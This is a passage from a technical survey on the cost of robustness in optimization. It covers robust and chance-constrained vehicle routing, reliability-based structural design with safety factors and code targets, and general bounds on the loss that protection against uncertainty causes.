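The set of solved problems changes from row to row. In the 13 problems that have a solution at every level, the average extra cost rises from almost zero to 1.7%, 3.3% and 5.1%. Nominal demand in these problems fills at most 88% of the fleet's capacity. Most of the other problems have fuller fleets, and at the 20% level nearly all of them have no robust plan. A real company would then hire another vehicle, but the study has no estimate of that cost, so its figures leave out the largest cost increases.

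In the problem with the 14.9% price, the price of robustness jumped even without an extra vehicle. Protecting against 5% increases in demand required much longer routes, and no robust plan existed for 10% increases.

The zero median at 5% may be too low. Seven of the solved problems have fleets that are at least 97% full. With five random scenarios, a customer's highest demand is on average about 4.2% above nominal, which would bring the total to at least 101% of capacity, so no robust plan should exist for these problems. A likely explanation is that the solver rounded demands down to whole units, so that a demand of 15 stayed at 15 after a 4% increase. If so, the plans at every level offer less protection than the stated percentages suggest.

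### Worst cases that can't happen together

The model of Sungur and colleagues also protects against too much. It tracks the load uᵢ that a vehicle has handled after visiting customer i, and requires uⱼ ≥ uᵢ + dⱼ if the vehicle goes on to customer j. Because the model fixes these loads in advance, it has to count every customer at its highest demand in any scenario, even if those highest demands occur in different scenarios. Fixing the storage costs too early caused the same problem in the previous section.

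*The Robust CVRP Under Demand Uncertainty* (Gounaris, Wiesemann and Floudas, 2013) avoids this by letting the loads depend on demand while the routes stay fixed. In its small example, two customers can each order up to 10 units, but never more than 10 together, and a vehicle carries 10. The best robust routes cost 65. If the planner assumes both customers order their maximum, they need separate vehicles and the cost rises to 80. Choosing the routes after seeing the demand would lower the worst-case cost from 65 to only 61.

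Not every limit on joint demand helps. Gounaris and colleagues prove that a limit on all customers' total demand has no effect if it exceeds one vehicle's capacity and demands can fall to zero, because the unusually high orders could all be on the same route.

In an experiment by Sungur and colleagues with clustered customers, the extra cost of robust routes jumped as demand became more uncertain. They placed 49 customers with a demand of 100 units each in four clusters, three with 13 customers and one with ten, and used four vehicles that could each carry 1,500 units. If demand can rise by up to 15%, a cluster of 13 needs at most 1,495 units, so one vehicle is enough. If it can rise by up to 20%, the customers' highest demands over five scenarios average about 117 units each, or 1,517 for the cluster. A second vehicle then has to come from another cluster, and the extra cost rises sharply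 if the clusters are far apart. In any single scenario, however, the cluster needs only about 1,430 units on average, and it exceeds 1,500 about 0.02% of the time.

The jump disappeared when 25 of the 49 customers were around the depot. All vehicles pass through that area, so they can exchange customers without long detours.

In one of the study's tests, the simpler rule of leaving some capacity free in each vehicle did better than the robust plan. The test had 68 customers with a demand of 100 units each, demand increases of up to 15%, and four vehicles that each carry 2,100 units. Leaving 200 units free in each vehicle prevented all unmet demand at a lower cost than the robust plan. Leaving 300 units free cost the same as the robust plan, as expected, since both allow 18 customers per vehicle.

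### Limiting the probability of overload

In *Exact Algorithms for the Chance-Constrained Vehicle Routing Problem* (2016), Dinh, Fukasawa and Luedtke limit the probability that each vehicle's total load exceeds its capacity. High and low orders on the same route can then cancel. The cluster of 13 customers shows how much this matters if each demand independently rises by 0% to 20%, with all values equally likely:

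| Requirement | Capacity needed for the cluster |
|---|---|
| Every customer at its maximum | 1,560 |
| Every customer at a level it exceeds 10% of the time | 1,534 |
| Overload at most 5% of the time, only mean and variance known | 1,521 |
| Overload at most 5% of the time, total roughly normal | 1,464 |

A single vehicle with a capacity of 1,500 can serve the cluster only under the last requirement. Sungur and colleagues also tested a chance-constrained model, but it used the second requirement, which limits the risk for each customer separately. Its routes cost less than those of their robust model for increases of up to 5%, but more for increases of 10% and 15%.

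This result again depends on the orders varying independently. If a heat wave raised all 13 orders by the same random percentage, the single vehicle would be overloaded 23% of the time. Dinh and colleagues' method allows correlated demands, which most earlier exact methods did not.

The third requirement is distributionally robust. Ghosal and Wiesemann (2020) developed exact algorithms for such routing problems. *Recent Advances in Vehicle Routing with Stochastic Demands* (2023) notes that robust models tend to leave vehicles partly empty and need larger fleets. In the cluster, a shortfall of 21 units of capacity would be enough to require a second vehicle. Jia and Schrotenboer (2026), in *The Distributionally Robust Cyclic Inventory Routing Problem*, apply a similar constraint to a company that plans both its routes and its retailers' stocks.

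Gounaris and colleagues measured how much a planner saves by accepting some risk. Each demand could differ from its nominal value by up to 20%, with a standard deviation of 4%. On average over 20 problems, accepting a 1% risk that a given vehicle would be overloaded saved nothing compared with full protection. Accepting risks of 5%, 10% and 20% saved 1.6%, 3.6% and 5.2%. When the same limits applied to the risk that any vehicle would be overloaded, the savings were only 0.4%, 0.4% and 1.1%.

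In individual problems, the cost again fell in jumps as the risk per vehicle rose. With 18 customers and two vehicles, it was 212 at a 1% risk and 195 at 5%, and stayed there up to 20%. With 22 customers and three vehicles, it fell from 569 to 564 at 5%, stayed there at 10%, and fell to 544 at 20%.

Much of the remaining cost comes from the approximation. In a problem with 21 customers, the uncertainty set for a 1% risk still allows nine of them to each order 20% more than expected at the same time. A route with five equal customers therefore needs a buffer of 20% of its nominal load. If demands were independent and their total roughly normally distributed, a buffer of 4.2% would be enough.

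### Returning to the depot

When a vehicle runs out of goods, the driver can often return to the depot, reload and finish the route. Researchers call this kind of correction **recourse**. When recourse is possible, a fair baseline for the robust plan is the nominal plan's distance plus the distance of its occasional return trips.

In the example with the shops, suppose each demand independently rises by 0% to 20%. The robust plan always covers 300 km. Under the nominal plan, the eastern driver can serve the village first and the roadside shop on the way back. The crates run out at the roadside shop about 88% of the time, and a return trip adds 20 km. Very rarely, they run out in the village, which adds 100 km. The nominal plan averages about 218 km and has a worst case of 300 km, so the robust plan adds about 82 km on average without improving the worst case.

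A late delivery can cost far more than the extra distance, for example if it stops a factory or arrives after the shop has closed. If a return trip is impossible, the planner has to put a price on the unmet demand.

Sungur and colleagues compared their robust routes with a recourse model that knows each day's demands before the vehicles leave and chooses the best point for a return trip. They could solve this model only for 12 customers, in four clusters of three. Its average cost was the same as the robust plan's for demand increases of up to 15%, but much lower at 20%.

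Return trips probably explain little of this advantage when the clusters are far apart. Each vehicle carried 355 units, and three customers whose demands rise by random amounts of up to 20% together need more than that only about 0.3% of the time. The recourse model also calculates loads separately for each scenario, so it doesn't combine the highest demands from different scenarios. A fair test of recourse would compare it with a robust model that also calculates loads this way.

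### Slack capacity in benchmark problems

To measure the price reliably, researchers need optimal routes, which are hard to find. Pessoa, Poss and colleagues (2018), in *Branch-and-cut-and-price for the robust capacitated vehicle routing problem*, turn the robust problem into an ordinary one with several types of vehicle. If demand i can exceed dᵢ by up to d̂ᵢ and the budget is Γ, a route is robust exactly when

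Γλ + sum of ( dᵢ + max(0, d̂ᵢ − λ) ) over its customers ≤ C

for at least one λ ≥ 0. This is the dual form of the buffer from the knapsack section, and only a short list of values for λ matters. Each value acts like a vehicle type with capacity C − Γλ and its own list of demands, so existing algorithms for mixed fleets can solve the problem. The method solved 89 of the 90 problems from Gounaris and colleagues, all in less than two hours. An earlier method had solved 43.

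These 90 problems have much more spare capacity than the benchmarks they come from. Nominal demands are 0.9 times the original demands, maximum demands are 1.1 times the original, and vehicle capacity is 1.2 times the original. A fleet that was 95% full in the original problem is now 71% full under nominal demand and 87% full if every customer orders its maximum. The original optimal routes therefore remain feasible in the worst case, so the best robust plan costs no more than those routes.

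In the problem with 18 customers and two vehicles, the robust plan has a travel distance of 195, compared with 212 for the original nominal optimum. The larger vehicles save more distance than the protection adds, but their own cost isn't counted. A company can ignore that cost if it already owns vehicles that run half-empty, but not if it has to buy larger ones.

Pessoa and colleagues also created tighter problems, with demand increases of up to 10%, 30% or 50%. They first estimated the smallest capacity at which the given number of vehicles could serve all customers, then added some slack. Without that slack, costs "usually increased by large factors" over the nominal version, and they left such problems out as unrealistic. A company with time to hire another vehicle would seldom operate so close to its limit, but one with a fixed fleet may have no choice on a busy day.

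## Structural design: computed reliability against fixed safety factors

Structural engineers have long made bridges and aircraft wings stronger than the expected load requires by a fixed ratio, the **safety factor**. Like a delivery company that leaves a fixed share of each vehicle empty, they can do this without knowing how likely an overload is. Teichgraeber, Köhler and Straub (2021) trace the first design codes, which used a single overall factor, to the late 19th century. Engineers can now also estimate a design's probability of failure and look for the cheapest design that keeps it below a chosen limit. This makes some structures lighter and others heavier, because the same safety factor can give them very different levels of protection.

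### The reliability index

Suppose a steel bar has an average strength of 150 kN and carries an average load of 100 kN, so its safety factor is 1.5. Strength varies from bar to bar and the load varies over time. If both are normally distributed and independent, the difference between strength R and load S is also normal, and the bar fails when it falls below zero. The **reliability index** β measures how many standard deviations the average difference is above zero:

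β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

Here μ stands for a mean and σ for a standard deviation. The failure probability is Φ(−β), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −β. If strength has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean and load one of 20%, then β = 50/√(15² + 20²) = 2. Halving both standard deviations doubles β to 4:

| Variation in strength | Variation in load | β with a factor of 1.5 | Failure probability | Factor needed for β = 4 |
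|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 4.0 | 0.003% | 1.50 |
| 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 2.3% | 2.19 |
| 10% | 40% | 1.2 | 12% | 3.00 |

With the same safety factor of 1.5, the bar in the second row is about 700 times as likely to fail as the one in the first. The engineer would have to make it 46% stronger to match the first bar's reliability.

If strength varies by 25%, no safety factor can raise β to 4, because every 100 kN of average strength the engineer adds also adds 25 kN to the standard deviation. To reach 4, the engineer needs a more consistent material or better inspection.

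### Searching for a reliable design

Reliability-based design optimization looks for the cheapest design whose failure probability is low enough:

minimize C(d) subject to Prob( gᵢ(d, X) < 0 ) ≤ p for every constraint i

The list d holds the dimensions the engineer chooses, C is the weight or cost, and X contains the uncertain loads and material properties. Each gᵢ is a safety margin, such as strength minus load. The constraints on these margins are chance constraints, like those in the power grid, but each check of a design may require a long computer simulation.

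The direct method uses two nested searches. The outer search proposes a design. For each constraint, the inner search then looks for the most probable way in which that design could fail. It measures every uncertain quantity in standard deviations from its mean, so the nominal data lie at the origin, and finds the nearest point at which the margin is zero:

minimize ‖u‖ subject to gᵢ(d, u) = 0

This is the **most probable point**, and its distance from the origin is β. For the bar with variations of 10% and 20%, the strength at this point is 1.2 standard deviations below its mean and the load is 1.6 standard deviations above its mean. Both equal 132 kN, and the distance is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2. The outer search uses this result to change the design, and the inner search starts again.

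The failure probability Φ(−β) is exact only if the variables are normal and the boundary between safety and failure is flat. The method replaces a curved boundary with a flat one through the most probable point.

*Sequential Optimization and Reliability Assessment Method for Efficient Probabilistic Design* (Du and Chen, 2004) avoids the nested search with a method called SORA, which solves an ordinary optimization problem and then checks reliability. If a constraint is too likely to fail, SORA moves its boundary towards the safe side and optimizes again. Engineers can therefore use existing software for each step, as *Threshold shift method for reliability-based design optimization* (2019) explains. They stop when the moved constraint agrees closely enough with the probabilistic one.

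Suppose the bar must reach β = 2 at the lowest possible average strength. The nominal optimum is 100 kN, equal to the average load. In the reliability check, the worst combination two standard deviations away has a strength of 91.1 kN and a load of 135.8 kN, a shortfall of 44.7 kN. SORA therefore raises the average strength to 144.7 kN. This also increases the standard deviation of strength, so the required average rises again, to 149.4 and then 149.9 kN in the next two cycles, approaching the exact answer of 150. The shift is a buffer, like the one in a robust linear constraint, but SORA calculates it separately for each constraint and updates it as the design changes.

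The savings in computing time are large. For a car side-impact problem with ten constraints, Mansour and Olsson (2016), in *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment*, list 26,984 evaluations for the nested method above, 3,324 for a variant in which the inner search fixes the distance and looks for the smallest margin, and 415 for SORA.

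### Increases over the nominal optimum

The first column of results below shows the lightest or smallest design that meets every limit when all data equal their means:

| Problem | Allowed failure probability per constraint | Nominal optimum | Reliability-based design | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reducer (a small gearbox) | 0.135% | 2,994 cm³ | 3,039 cm³ | 1.5% |
| Car side impact | 10% | 23.5 kg | 24.8 kg | 5.5% |
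| Cantilever beam | 0.135% | 7.82 sq in | 9.51 sq in | 22% |
| Car side impact | 0.135% | 23.5 kg | 30.5 kg | 30% |

A failure probability of 0.135% corresponds to β = 3. The nominal designs are no more usable than the nominal antenna was, because an optimizer removes material until at least one margin is zero, and normal variation then violates that limit about half the time.

The gearbox needs little extra material because, in the usual version of the test, only its dimensions vary, while the loads and material properties are exact. The dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.005 cm, about 0.14% of the gear's width. In *Reliability based-design optimization using the directional bat algorithm*, Chakri, Yang and colleagues (2017) prefer a harder version in which some of the other data are also uncertain.

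The beam, from *Cutting the Double Loop* (del Rosario, Fenrich and Iaccarino, 2018), is fixed at one end and carries a vertical and a sideways load at the other. The vertical load varies by 10%, the sideways load by 20%, and the strength and stiffness of the material by 5%. Unlike the truss described earlier, the beam has to withstand main loads larger than planned, so it needs more material.

The car problem comes closest to a real structure. Its formulas summarize 33 computer simulations of a passenger car struck from the side. The objective is the weight of the parts whose thickness the engineer can change, and the constraints limit the forces on a crash dummy, the deflection of its ribs, and the speed at which the door and the pillar behind it move inwards.

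A stricter target makes the car much heavier because the most efficient parts to thicken reach their maximum thickness. At a 10% failure probability, the optimizer mainly thickens two of the seven parts. At 0.135%, both are as thick as allowed, so it has to thicken others. One of these adds more than three times as much weight for the same reduction in the force on the pelvis.

The flat approximation can make this increase look smaller than it is. Chakri and colleagues report a design of 28.55 kg for β = 3 and believe it is the best known, which would make the increase 21%. Mansour and Olsson tested a design of the same weight, found with the same approximation, in a billion random trials. It exceeded the pelvis force limit 0.62% of the time, more than four times as often as allowed. SORA's design, at 28.65 kg, exceeded it 0.37% of the time. Mansour and Olsson's own method accounts for the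 curvature of the boundary and gives the 30.5 kg design, which exceeds the limit about 0.15% of the time.

The error probably occurs because the pelvis force rises if the barrier hits the car on either side of the planned position, and a flat surface through a single point can't represent both cases. In some other problems the flat approximation overstates the risk, which makes the design heavier than necessary.

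Extra reliability still takes noticeably more material when software can also decide where to put the material. *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026) designed a three-dimensional cantilever with and without a limit on the failure probability. The design without the limit, which was already robust in a weaker sense, filled 19% of the available volume and failed 4.7% of the time. The design with the limit filled 23%, about a fifth more, and failed 1.2% of the time, about a quarter as often.

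### Savings over safety factors

A company that already uses safety factors will care more about how much material it can save. If the engineer multiplies both of the cantilever beam's average loads by 1.5 and then optimizes, the beam needs a cross-section of 10.09 square inches. The reliability-based design needs 9.51 square inches, which makes it 6% lighter than the safety-factor design but 22% heavier than the nominal optimum.

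The 6% saving comes entirely from accepting a higher risk. The beam with the safety factor has a reliability index of about 3.9, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.005% instead of the allowed 0.135%. A reliability-based design with the same index would also need about 10.09 square inches.

Del Rosario and colleagues found a similar gap with a US regulation that requires aircraft designers to use a "basis value" for material strength, a cautious estimate that nearly all specimens should exceed. Using basis values with a probabilistic treatment of the loads gave a beam of 10.05 square inches with a failure probability of about 0.005% for each limit.

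Reliability-based design can also save material without raising the risk when a structure's parts differ in uncertainty. Suppose a structure contains both bars from the start of this section and fails if either bar fails. One bar has variations of 5% and 10%, and the other has 10% and 20%. With a safety factor of 1.5 for each, the chance of failure is about 2.3%, nearly all of it from the more variable bar. Factors of 1.30 for the steadier bar and 1.54 for the other give a slightly lower risk with 5% less total strength. Factors of 1.35 and 1.65 keep the original total strength and cut the risk to 0.8%.

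A fixed rule can also give too little protection. Del Rosario and colleagues examined a cylinder under tension whose load and strength both vary by 10%. The aviation rules combine the basis value with a factor of 1.5 on the load. If test data are plentiful, this amounts to a total factor of about 1.95 on mean values. Limiting the failure probability to 1% would require a factor of only 1.40, so the rules use 40% more material than necessary. Limiting it to one in ten million would require a factor of 2.31, so the rules leave the cylinder 15% too weak for that target.

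All these probabilities depend on how well the engineer knows the material. For the beam, del Rosario and colleagues also computed designs with an extra margin for errors in the estimated material properties, aiming for 95% confidence that the true reliability met the target. The average area was 9.93 square inches with 100 material tests and 9.58 with 1,000, so more testing saved 3.5% of the material. Designs that treated the estimates as exact were lighter, but too many missed the target.

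The starting design of the car problem shows how a poor baseline can distort such comparisons. The design with a 10% failure probability is 15% lighter than the starting design, which weighs 29.17 kg. But even with all data at their means, the starting design has a rib deflection of about 33 mm, which exceeds the 32 mm limit.

### How codes set their targets

A higher reliability target increases building costs and lowers the expected cost of failure. Code writers look for the balance between the two:

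total cost = building cost + cost of failure × Φ(−β)

Suppose each additional unit of β adds 1% to the building cost, and a failure would cost five times as much as the building. The total expected cost is then lowest at β = 3.25. If a failure would cost fifty times as much as the building, the best β is 3.90. A tenfold increase in the cost of failure therefore justifies spending only another 0.65% of the building cost, because the failure probability falls quickly as β rises.

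The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of experts, used cost-benefit calculations for simple example structures to recommend targets. JCSS's *Target Reliability* gives these values of β for one year:

| Cost of making the structure safer | Minor consequences of failure | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
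| Low | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Failure has minor consequences for structures such as silos and masts, moderate consequences for those such as offices and apartment buildings, and large consequences for those such as hospitals and major bridges. The most common case is β = 4.2, or a failure probability of about one in 100,000 per year.

JCSS recommends a lower reliability target if load or strength varies by more than 40%, as in many earthquake calculations, because high reliability would be too expensive. If both vary by less than 10%, it recommends a higher target. Existing structures usually get lower targets too, since strengthening a finished building costs more than adding material during design. Balancing cost against reliability is harder when lives are at stake, because someone must decide how much to spend to save a life.

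EN 1990, the European standard on the basis of structural design, is stricter. Its first-generation targets are:

| Consequences of failure | β for one year | β for 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Medium | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| High | 5.2 | 4.3 |

The 50-year values of β are lower because a building has more time to fail. An annual probability of 1.3 in a million, which corresponds to β = 4.7, adds up to about 65 in a million over 50 years. This annual probability is a tenth of the JCSS value for an ordinary building.

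The first generation of Eurocodes still applies to construction in the UK, but BSI, the national standards body, will withdraw it on 30 March 2028, according to its *Eurocode* (2026). The targets for the second generation are still under discussion, according to Formichi, Landi and Croce's *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (2025). The international standard ISO 2394, *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015), sets out how to make such decisions but doesn't prescribe detailed design values.

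Most engineers never calculate β. Code writers turn the target into **partial safety factors**, separate factors for loads and materials. For the bar with β = 2, strength and load are both 132 kN at the most probable point. The code could therefore require engineers to multiply the average load by 1.32 and divide the average strength by 1.14, which together give the original factor of 1.5. Actual codes usually start from cautious values instead of averages. The partial factors have to cover many different structures, so any one structure may be safer or less safe than the target.

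A designer can also apply the cost balance to a single structure. Beck and Gomes compare deterministic and reliability-based optimization with risk-based optimization, which adds the expected cost of failure to the objective. Risk-based optimization therefore calculates the best failure probability, so the designer doesn't have to set it in advance.

A target failure probability also doesn't reflect how bad a failure is. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues, 2021) points out that a load 0.01 kN above the limit counts the same as one 100 kN above it. The paper recommends measures that include the size of the excess, such as conditional value-at-risk or the closely related buffered failure probability. *S-BORM* (2022) used buffered failure probability to design a beam propped up by a bar. Reducing that probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000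 raised the cost by 32%, from 2,334 to 3,091.

### Failures outside the calculation

The computed probabilities leave out most of the reasons structures fail. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* reports that human error is associated with the great majority of structural failures. An engineer may overlook a load, or a builder may leave out reinforcement. JCSS states that its targets apply to structures as designed, not as built, and exclude failures due to human error or ignorance. Thorburn and MacArthur object that too much attention to partial safety factors "disguises the real risk of failure", which they attribute to gross errors in design and construction.

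Suppose 1% of bars have a mistake that reduces their average strength by a fifth. The steadier bar with a safety factor of 1.5 has a computed failure probability of 0.003%. With the mistake, its average strength falls from 150 to 120 kN, and it fails 4.3% of the time. The actual failure probability over all bars is therefore 0.046%, about 15 times the computed one. Halving the number of mistakes would lower it to 0.025%, while making the correctly built bars perfectly safe would lower it only to 0.043%.

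The size of the factor still matters. If the engineer reduces it from 1.5 to 1.36, the computed index falls to 3, a bar with the mistake fails 21% of the time, and the failure probability over all bars rises to 0.35%. Extra strength provides some protection against moderate mistakes that the calculation ignores, as the larger buffers did against wrong forecasts in the power grid, but it does little against serious ones. If a mistake halves the strength, the bar will almost certainly fail with either factor.

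Engineers also can't assign a probability to a type of failure nobody has thought of. *Safe Design* distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are unknown or only vaguely known, and argues that safe design requires more than minimizing the computed risk. Del Rosario and colleagues agree that their method could never replace safety factors, because the factors also have to cover "unknown unknowns".

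Defenders of probabilistic design reply that the figures are useful for comparing designs, even if they don't predict how often structures will fail. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilistic analysis helps engineers set priorities and judge the effect of safety measures, but usually can't provide an objective failure probability. Safety factors are indispensable for dangers that can't be assigned a meaningful probability.

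Comparing designs by computed risk works best when the dangers the model omits are about the same for each design. If two versions of a beam use the same material, builders and inspections, an engineer can reasonably prefer the one with the lower computed risk at the same weight. The comparison is less reliable between a familiar heavy structure and a new slender one, because the new one may fail in ways the model doesn't include. An optimizer makes this problem worse because it removes any strength the constraints don't require, and that strength may have been the only protection against a danger the model omits.

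## When protection is cheap and when it is expensive

The prices of robustness reported so far, listed in the table, range from almost nothing to 260%. "Full" protection means the plan works for every value in the uncertainty set.

| Case | Protection against | Strength | Price | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug production | Agent content off by 0.5% or 2% | Full | 5.95% of profit | Nominal profit |
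| NETLIB linear programs | Coefficients off by 0.1% | Full | At most 1% | Nominal optimum |
| PILOT4 | Coefficients off by 2% | Full | 7.1% | Nominal optimum |
| Ring antenna | Weights off by 0.1% | Ellipsoidal set | 260% | Nominal design with perfect weights |
| Truss | Extra loads up to 10% of the main load | Ellipsoidal set | 0.2% | Nominal truss under the main load |
| Knapsack, 200 items | Weights off by 10% | Risk below 0.6%; full | 1.5%; 5.5% | Nominal value |
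| 150 stocks | Low returns | Γ = 20 | 2.7% of return, 16% of profit | Stock with the highest expected return |
| Iowa road network | Delays on links | 5% risk | 183% | Nominal travel cost |
| Prostate treatment | Shifts of 5 to 8 mm | Listed scenarios | Bladder share at high dose falls by 1 point | Plan with a safety margin |
| Head-and-neck treatment | One more millimetre of shift | Listed scenarios | 1.0 Gy of organ dose | Plan with 1 mm less protection |
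| 64 risky assets | Random returns | 5% risk | 38% of profit | Profit if all returns are average |
| Polish grid | Wind forecast errors | About 0.25% risk per line | Under 1% | Standard plan |
| Three factories | Demand off by 20% | Full | At least 3.4% on average, 30.5% guaranteed | Nominal optimum |
| Distillation column | Changing load and feed | 28 scenarios | 5% adjustable; 39% fixed | Lowest nominal operating cost |
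| Delivery routes | Demand up to 10% higher | Mixtures of five scenarios | Median 2.0% | Nominal routes, solved problems only |
| Gearbox | Varying dimensions | 0.135% risk per limit | 1.5% | Nominal optimum |
| Cantilever beam | Varying loads and material | 0.135% risk per limit | 22%; −6% | Nominal optimum; safety factor of 1.5 |
| Car side impact | Varying structure and impact | 10% risk; 0.135% risk per limit | 5.5%; 30% | Nominal optimum |

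Many of these lines can't be compared directly. The antenna, the beam and the car have nominal baselines that nobody could achieve in practice. The two radiotherapy lines compare one protected plan with another. For the Iowa roads, the 64 assets, the distillation column and the second factory figure, the price is the gap between a guaranteed value and a nominal one, and part of that gap is the damage bad data would do under any plan.

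A large gap also means that the nominal plan can perform badly, as Royset (2022) points out for problems with an uncertain objective. The robust plan has the lowest worst-case objective value of all plans, so if that value is far above the nominal optimum, the nominal plan must do at least as badly for some data in the set.

NETLIB, PILOT4, the knapsack and the truss are easier to compare because in each case the loss is measured under nominal data. For each 1% of error, full protection lowered the objective by about 3.6% in PILOT4 and 0.55% in the knapsack. For the truss, the loss was about 0.02% for each 1% of extra load.

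### Shifts and buffers

How much value protection gives up depends largely on whether it moves a decision away from a smooth optimum or holds back capacity that the nominal plan would use. Suppose a planner maximizes 1 − (x − 1)², which peaks at 1 when x = 1. Moving to x = 0.9 lowers the value to 0.99, a loss of 1%. If the planner instead maximizes x subject to x ≤ 1, the best value is again 1, but a buffer of 0.1 lowers it to 0.9, a loss of 10%.

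| Shift or buffer | Loss at the smooth optimum | Loss at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 30% |

For a small shift s or a small buffer b, the general formulas are:

smooth optimum: loss ≈ ½ · |f″(x\*)| · s²

binding constraint: loss ≈ μ · b

At a smooth optimum x\* the slope is zero, so only the curvature f″ matters. The loss is **second-order**, so halving the shift cuts it to a quarter. At a binding constraint the loss is **first-order**, and halving the buffer only halves it. The factor μ is the constraint's shadow price, or how much one more unit of capacity would improve the objective.

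Werner (2010), in *Costs and benefits of robust optimization*, proves a general upper limit of this first-order kind. For a convex problem and a small uncertainty set of diameter δ,

robust optimum ≤ nominal optimum + 2μLδ + smaller terms

Here μ is the largest shadow price, and L limits how fast the objective and constraints can change. The result requires a plan that satisfies the nominal constraints with room to spare. Without one, the price of robustness can jump however small the errors are, as in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's example with the coefficient 0. The price can also grow faster than the errors when the data enter through a square root, which has an infinite slope at zero. In one of Werner's examples, an error of 0.01 worsens an optimum of −1 by 0.2, and an error of 0.0001 worsens it by 0.02.

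Protecting the truss sacrifices little performance, partly because compliance grows with the square of the load. A side load one tenth the size of the main load produces the same compliance with only about a hundredth of the stiffness.

### Errors in the objective

Second-order losses are common when only the objective is uncertain. In distributionally robust optimization, the planner minimizes the highest average cost over all probability distributions close to the estimated one. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that for a small uncertainty set of size ε this is nearly the same as minimizing

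average cost + √ε · S

S measures how sensitive the average cost is to errors in the distribution. For a common class of uncertainty sets, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost. The nominal plan already minimizes the average cost, so if that cost is smooth, a small shift away from the plan raises it only in proportion to the square of the shift, while S usually falls in proportion to the shift itself. The first bit of protection should therefore reduce S by much more than it raises the average cost.

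Even a second-order loss in average performance can be large. Gotoh and colleagues consider a retailer who pays 2 for each item, sells it for 10 and loses another 4 for each unit of unmet demand. Demand is usually around 10 but occasionally around 100. The nominal order is 24 items, with an average profit of 13.2 and a sensitivity of 211. A slightly robust order lowers the sensitivity by 10% (the paper's text gives 7.7%), to 190, but lowers the average profit by 22%, to 10.3. An order of 44 items lowers the sensitivity only a little further, to 186, and reduces the average profit to 3.3.

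The percentages are high because the average profit is small. A loss of 2.9 is large relative to the average profit of 13.2, but small relative to the standard deviation, which is more than ten times that average. The type of protection also matters. If the uncertainty set only limits how much more likely each outcome can become, the retailer orders 18 items instead of 44, which makes the largest losses worse because they occur when demand is unexpectedly high.

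Linear programs have no smooth optimum, since the best plan normally lies at a corner of the feasible region. Even so, Gancarova and Todd (2018), in *A Robust Robust Optimization Result*, find a second-order loss on average when someone optimizes a slightly wrong linear objective. If the true and the wrong objective point in random directions at an angle α to each other, then for any bounded, closed feasible region

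average loss / average range = (1 − cos α)/2 ≈ α²/4

The range is the difference between the best and worst true values in the region. In the approximation, α is in radians. At an angle of 10 degrees, the loss is 0.76% of the range.

The proof splits the true objective into cos α times the wrong objective plus sin α times a third, random one. The random objective is as likely to raise the chosen plan's value as to lower it, so its contribution averages zero. In a linear program, a small error usually leaves the best corner unchanged, and when the best corner does change, the old and new corners have nearly the same value.

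The formula divides one average by another, which isn't the same as averaging the percentage loss. Gancarova and Todd therefore simulated two NETLIB problems, with at least 10,000 pairs of objectives for each angle, and found that the two measures were close. But the result depends on errors being equally likely in every direction. In the worst case the loss is first-order. For a region that fits inside a ball of radius 1 and contains one of radius 0.2, the loss from the same 10-degree error can be as much as 60% of the range.

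### One more unit of Γ

For linear programs with a budget of uncertainty, Bertsimas and Sim derive the first-order price exactly. In the dual form of the buffer, Γλ + p₁ + … + pₙ, raising Γ by a small amount increases the buffer at the rate λ, which is roughly the size of the next-largest deviation. Each unit of buffer worsens the objective by the shadow price μ. Except at isolated values of Γ, where the rate can jump, the result is

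loss per unit of Γ = λ · μ

The 200-item knapsack fits this well, although its decisions are yes or no. Raising Γ by one adds at most 2.9 to the buffer, or 0.07% of the capacity of 4,000, and lowers the value by 0.04%. Each 1% of the capacity held as buffer therefore lowers the value by roughly 0.6%, about the same rate as under full protection.

As Γ grows, the price of robustness can rise at an increasing or decreasing rate. For a fixed plan, λ falls because the buffer already covers the largest deviations. But μ tends to rise because the planner gives up the least valuable uses of the capacity first. If only the objective is uncertain, μ is always 1, so the guaranteed cost rises fastest at the start and flattens later.

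*Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (Jaradat, Himelic and Patankar, 2026) has a curve of this kind. A Californian agency that buys electricity for local residents had to plan its power supply from 2025 to 2040 without knowing future wholesale prices. The guaranteed cost rose by about 14% when 28% of the prices could take their worst values, but by only about 15% at the highest values of Γ. As Γ increased, the agency planned fewer solar plants for exporting power, so less of its budget depended on market prices.

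The researchers then tested the plans on up to 157 price paths:

| Γ | Cost at forecast prices | Average cost | Average of the costliest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.2 billion | $4.9 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 8% | $5.5 billion | $5.3 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 40% | $5.8 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.8 billion |

Jaradat and colleagues conclude that Γ = 8% removes about half of the downside risk, because the costliest 5% of cases exceed the forecast cost by 0.6% instead of 1.3%. But the forecast cost is higher than under the nominal plan, and even in the costliest 5% of cases the agency would have paid less with the nominal plan. Protection made costs more predictable, but it would save money only if prices turned out worse than in most of the simulations.

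The price bends the other way in Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*. This study simulated the placement of 20 military assets, such as aircraft and fuel depots, at eight bases in the Indo-Pacific. A parameter ε sets how strongly the planner expects attacks to concentrate on the most valuable bases. The price is the loss in the average strategic value of the bases used:

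| ε | Price | Worst-case readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.261 |
| 0.2 | About 0% | 0.260 |
| 0.4 | 2.1% | 0.271 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 0.309 |

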